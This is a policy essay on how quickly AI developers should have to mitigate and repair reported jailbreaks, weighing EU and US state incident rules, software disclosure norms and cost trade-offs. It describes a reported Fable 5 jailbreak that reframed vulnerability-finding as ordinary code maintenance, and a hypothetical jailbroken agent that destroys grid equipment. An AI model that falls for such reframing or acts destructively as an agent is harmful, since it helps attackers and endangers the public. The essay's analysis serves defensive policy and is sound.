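Anthropic and Google are much more precise about other people's software, giving its maintainers a set number of days to fix a vulnerability. Part of the difference is technical, because a fix for a software bug is easier to verify than a fix for a jailbreak. That would justify a cautious promise about fixes, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't set a deadline for confirming a report or deploying a first mitigation.

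### One flaw under all the rules

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak to a large developer on 1 February 2027. The developer has signed the EU's Code and offers its model in Europe, California and New York. On 10 February, attackers use the jailbreak to run the model as an unsupervised agent, and it destroys control equipment in a European electricity network.

| Date | What happens | What the rules require |
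|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The researcher reports the jailbreak | No incident report and no fixed repair date |
| 10 February | The attack takes place | Nothing yet, because the developer doesn't know its model was involved |
| 12 February, noon | The developer links the attack to its model | Code: first report by 14 February |
| 15 February, noon | The developer learns that the damage exceeds $1 billion | New York: report by noon on 18 February. California: report by 2 March |
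| 20 February | A new classifier blocks the technique | No rule set this date |
| 14 March | The developer is still retraining the model | Code: four-week update, if the first report went in on 14 February |
| 1 April | A retrained model replaces the old one, and the developer closes the incident | California and New York: transparency report by release, if the model is substantially modified |
| 31 May | | Code: last day for the final report |

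If the developer also learned at noon on 15 February that the blackout was endangering hospital patients, it would have until noon the next day under both state laws to tell an appropriate authority. If the damage came to only $900 million and at most 50 people were seriously hurt or killed, probably neither state would require a report, and only the EU's deadlines would apply. The same attack in December 2026 would start every deadline in the table except New York's.

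In this example, the developer deploys the mitigation 19 days after the researcher's report and the retrained model 59 days after it. If the developer had taken twice as long over both, it would have sent the AI Office more updates but missed no fixed legal deadline. The Commission could have started an evaluation before the attack and then requested a mitigation, but it would not have learned of the jailbreak through the incident rules.

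## How short should repair deadlines be?

None of the main AI laws gives developers a fixed number of days to repair a flawed model. To set a deadline, lawmakers would have to decide whether dangerous flaws should get less time than minor ones and whether a temporary block counts as a repair. Some flaws have no known remedy, which is an argument against setting any deadline.

### One period for every flaw

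The best-known example of a single deadline comes from Google's Project Zero, which gives software vendors 90 days to fix any flaw, mild or severe, unless attackers are already exploiting it. The main advantage is that nobody has to agree on how dangerous a flaw is before the 90 days begin. A vendor can't gain time by arguing for a lower rating, and everyone can work out the latest publication date from the first day.

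But 90 days may now be too long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the views of Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. He says the 90-day norm assumes that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, that anyone else who finds it will also take their time, that the vendor has a head start on the patch, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into an attack. When Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With a language model's help, he turned security patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but outsiders who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours. Anand wants vendors to fix critical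 bugs immediately and researchers to push for shorter deadlines.

Only part of this applies to hosted AI models. Several people can find the same jailbreak, but attackers can't examine a repair that stays on the developer's servers. They see only that a prompt has stopped working. Users don't have to install anything, so the deadline needs to cover only the developer's work. This supports a shorter deadline than for software, though nobody has shown how much shorter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a limited embargo with "reasonable time to fix" but don't give a number of days.

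### Shorter periods for dangerous flaws

CISA sets repair deadlines for US federal agencies according to how dangerous a vulnerability is. From 2027, Anthropic will do the same for vulnerabilities Claude finds in other people's software. Anthropic also proposes to use severity ratings to decide how it responds to jailbreaks in its own models, but it hasn't set a number of days for any rating.

The case for this approach is that developers have a limited number of engineers. Suppose one team has to repair two flaws, and each repair takes 20 days. One flaw allows 100 harmful uses a day and the other allows one. If the team repairs the worse flaw first, there will be 2,040 harmful uses before both are fixed, compared with 4,020 if it starts with the minor one. Either order meets a 90-day deadline, so a uniform deadline gives the team no reason to choose the better one.

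However, someone has to rate the flaw first, and a flaw can be rated more severe because it is hard to fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale, for example, lets a rater raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term mitigation. If higher levels brought shorter deadlines, the flaws that take longest to repair could get the least time. The developer could then meet the deadline only by restricting or withdrawing the model. That might be right for a catastrophic flaw, but lawmakers should then describe the deadline as one for withdrawal.

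### Separate deadlines for mitigation and remediation

A developer can often block a known attack technique long before it can retrain the model. A single deadline would therefore either be too short for retraining or let the developer leave the flaw open for months. Setting one deadline for the block and a later one for retraining would avoid this problem.

In the work discussed here, no one has proposed exactly this for AI models, but several people and organisations have accepted parts of it. O'Brien and colleagues separated containment from remediation in 2023 without setting a deadline for either. CISA gives agencies more time to fix some vulnerabilities once they have disconnected the affected machine. Anthropic's promise about the most severe jailbreaks covers only the start of mitigation.

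The second deadline may have little force, though. Once a classifier has stopped most of the harm, the developer has less reason to spend months fixing the cause, and a regulator has less reason to insist on it. This may be acceptable if the classifier keeps working, but somebody has to keep testing it.

### No fixed period

Statements from Google and Anthropic support this position, although neither company was discussing legal deadlines. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible". Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If the companies are right, a deadline for removing the underlying weakness would force developers either to withdraw their models or to claim repairs they hadn't made.

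Google's team also describes the difficulty of reproducing a reported problem before any repair can start. When staff can't reproduce it, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the problem appears only about once in a hundred attempts. In the last case, they would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An engineer can automate those attempts, but only if the report includes the model version and the earlier part of the conversation.

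These are good reasons not to require a complete fix by a fixed date, but much weaker reasons not to set deadlines for replying to a report, trying to reproduce the problem or blocking one known technique.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's claim that jailbreaks need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues proposed Rapid Response, the research that best supports this view, because no defence had achieved perfect robustness, which is close to Google's own premise. Their best method changes only the classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are therefore describing a way to mitigate one class of jailbreaks, not the remedy for all of them that Google is discussing.

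A quick block may mitigate an attack only temporarily. In that experiment, retraining cut the success rate of altered attacks by 93.6%. With the same reduction, an attack that used to work half the time would take about 31 attempts on average to succeed, assuming the attempts are independent. This would give the developer time to notice the attacker and close the account, but it wouldn't stop someone with many accounts.

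A more substantial disagreement is over whether developers should invite reports. Google said in October 2025 that a reward programme was not "the right format" for problems with a model's content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. One reason it had given earlier was that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* likewise cover some prompt injections that harm other users but exclude jailbreaks in a person's own session. That distinction makes sense when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but much less sense when a user gets instructions for a weapon, because the victims will be people outside the session.

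Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better argument. If a few examples are enough to block a technique, a report is valuable even when the underlying weakness is permanent. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks after the model had answered, but a developer that fails to notice them has nothing to train on until someone reports one.

### David Sacks and the Fable 5 jailbreak

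The same confusion about what counts as a fix affected the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that the next day David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, claimed officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused to do either. Sacks said the government would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the flaw, and he considered the matter easy to resolve. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

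Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes her account of it. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to look for security problems but repaired them when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. An attacker could learn from the repairs where the vulnerabilities were, but programmers need the same help to protect their software. Moussouris concluded that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She and about 100 other security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, partly because other models could do similar work.

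The outcome supports part of each argument. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique almost completely, so Sacks was right that the company could do something. But it also interrupted ordinary coding more often, as Moussouris had predicted. Her claim holds if a fix has to separate attackers from defenders, because both can send identical requests. Anthropic's later description of its safeguards lists fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as a benign use that its classifiers should allow, so the new classifier blocks some requests that it should allow by the company's own standard.

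The blogger thezvi says in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand a takedown for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. A government could follow this approach by ordering a short suspension on suspicion, then requiring evidence before extending it.

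### The cost of a quick block

The exposure formula has no term for the harmless requests that a mitigation blocks. To add one, let *h* be the number of blocked harmless requests that would be as bad as one harmful use, and let *b* be the number the mitigation blocks each day. As before, *a* is the number of harmful uses a day, *r* the share the mitigation stops, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ the days of mitigation and remediation. The total cost, measured in blocked harmless requests, is

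*ha*·*t*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*ha*·(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *b*·(*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Each day of the mitigation prevents harm worth *rha* and costs *b*, so it is worth having when *rha* is greater than *b*.

Suppose attackers use a jailbreak 20 times a day. After one day, the developer can deploy a broad block that stops 90% of the harmful uses but also blocks 20,000 harmless requests a day. A narrower repair that stops the jailbreak without blocking any harmless requests will be ready on day 31. The table compares a dangerous jailbreak with a minor one.

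| | Dangerous jailbreak (*h* = 10,000) | Minor jailbreak (*h* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad block on day 1, narrow repair on day 31 | 1,400,000 | 604,000 |
| Narrow repair only, on day 31 | 6,200,000 | 31,000 |

Blocking at once reduces the total cost of the dangerous jailbreak by more than three-quarters but makes the total for the minor one almost 20 times higher. In the minor case, a law that required every developer to block every jailbreak within a day would therefore do more harm than good. The two options have the same total cost when *h* is about 1,100.

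Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes a quick block easier to justify. If getting the weaker model's answer is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the break-even value of *h* falls to about 220. Withdrawing the whole model stops all the harmful uses but is much harder to justify. If the model receives 10 million harmless requests a day, one harmful use would have to be as bad as 500,000 blocked requests.

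Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 resembles the first case. Anthropic had concluded from its tests that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help not available elsewhere, which implies a very high *h*. The Amazon technique looks more like the second case if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

Nobody has published all the inputs for any real flaw. Developers don't say how often attackers try a particular jailbreak. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Fable 5 classifier gives *r* only for the reported technique. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports an early estimate from Anthropic that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That estimate can't supply *b*, because it includes requests the classifier was right to block and predates the classifier for the Amazon technique.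 Choosing *h* is partly a moral judgement. People can estimate the damage from a cyberattack, but they may disagree about how many programmers it is acceptable to interrupt to prevent one.

### Side effects and possible remedies

The easiest way to meet a deadline is to block the reported wording and leave similar attacks working. Some companies did this with biased answers even without a deadline, according to the GDELT Project. A regulator could require that a fix also block variants the developer hasn't seen, which the reporter or an outside tester would supply. Project Zero's rule that an incomplete fix does not get a new deadline would also help. Testing against variants would take the developer more time, so the regulator would have to accept a longer deadline.

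If dangerous flaws have shorter deadlines, developers can gain time by rating them as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rating criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them, and ideally to let people who report flaws appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and published statistics would include these decisions. This seems better than asking a regulator to rate every flaw, though the expert would need access to the model and the confidential prompts.

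Developers may also become less willing to accept reports if each one starts a repair deadline. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. A deadline that began when each report arrived would have applied to more than 110 reports that led to no change. If the deadline began only once the company had confirmed the flaw, the company could delay confirming it. A short deadline for confirming or rejecting a report, followed by a separate one for mitigation, would reduce both problems.

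An outside organisation could also record when a developer receives a report. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send reports to anyone who subscribed to the relevant tags. Meta, for example, could receive every report about Llama 3.3. But a company could avoid deadlines by not subscribing, so the law would have to treat a report to the centre as a report to the developer, even if the developer had not subscribed.

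If a deadline expires without a fix, publishing a jailbreak can do more damage than publishing a software flaw. An organisation that learns of a flaw in its server can disconnect the server, but the public can't protect itself from other people's use of a chatbot, and attackers can copy a published prompt immediately. This is a good reason for researchers to keep the prompts confidential even after the deadline, and to disclose only the type of flaw that remains unfixed.

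The lack of a deadline doesn't prevent early publication, though. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers may publish to force a quick repair, and a firm date would give them a reason to wait. Google has a more permissive policy for the AI bugs its programme does cover. It asks for reasonable notice before publication but doesn't try to control what researchers disclose.

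A developer that can't repair a flaw in time can withdraw the model. Anthropic did this in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived just after 5 pm Eastern Time and that both models were offline by 10 pm. Security professionals argued in the open letter that the withdrawal took the best tools away from defenders without good reason. To make unnecessary withdrawals less likely, a rule could let a tested mitigation satisfy the first deadline and allow extensions when an independent rater finds that an outage would do more harm than the flaw. Customers who can't do without the model would still need a fallback, because a real emergency might justify shutting it down.

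Publishing repair times would put some pressure on developers without forcing them to withdraw a model or rush a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that their proposed clearing house could later provide a basis for mandatory deadlines. Publishing repair times first makes sense because the few now public are too little evidence for setting a deadline. As with software patches, the published figures would have to include flaws that are still open. They should also include the number of reports each developer rejected, because a developer could improve its average by rejecting reports of flaws that are hard to fix.
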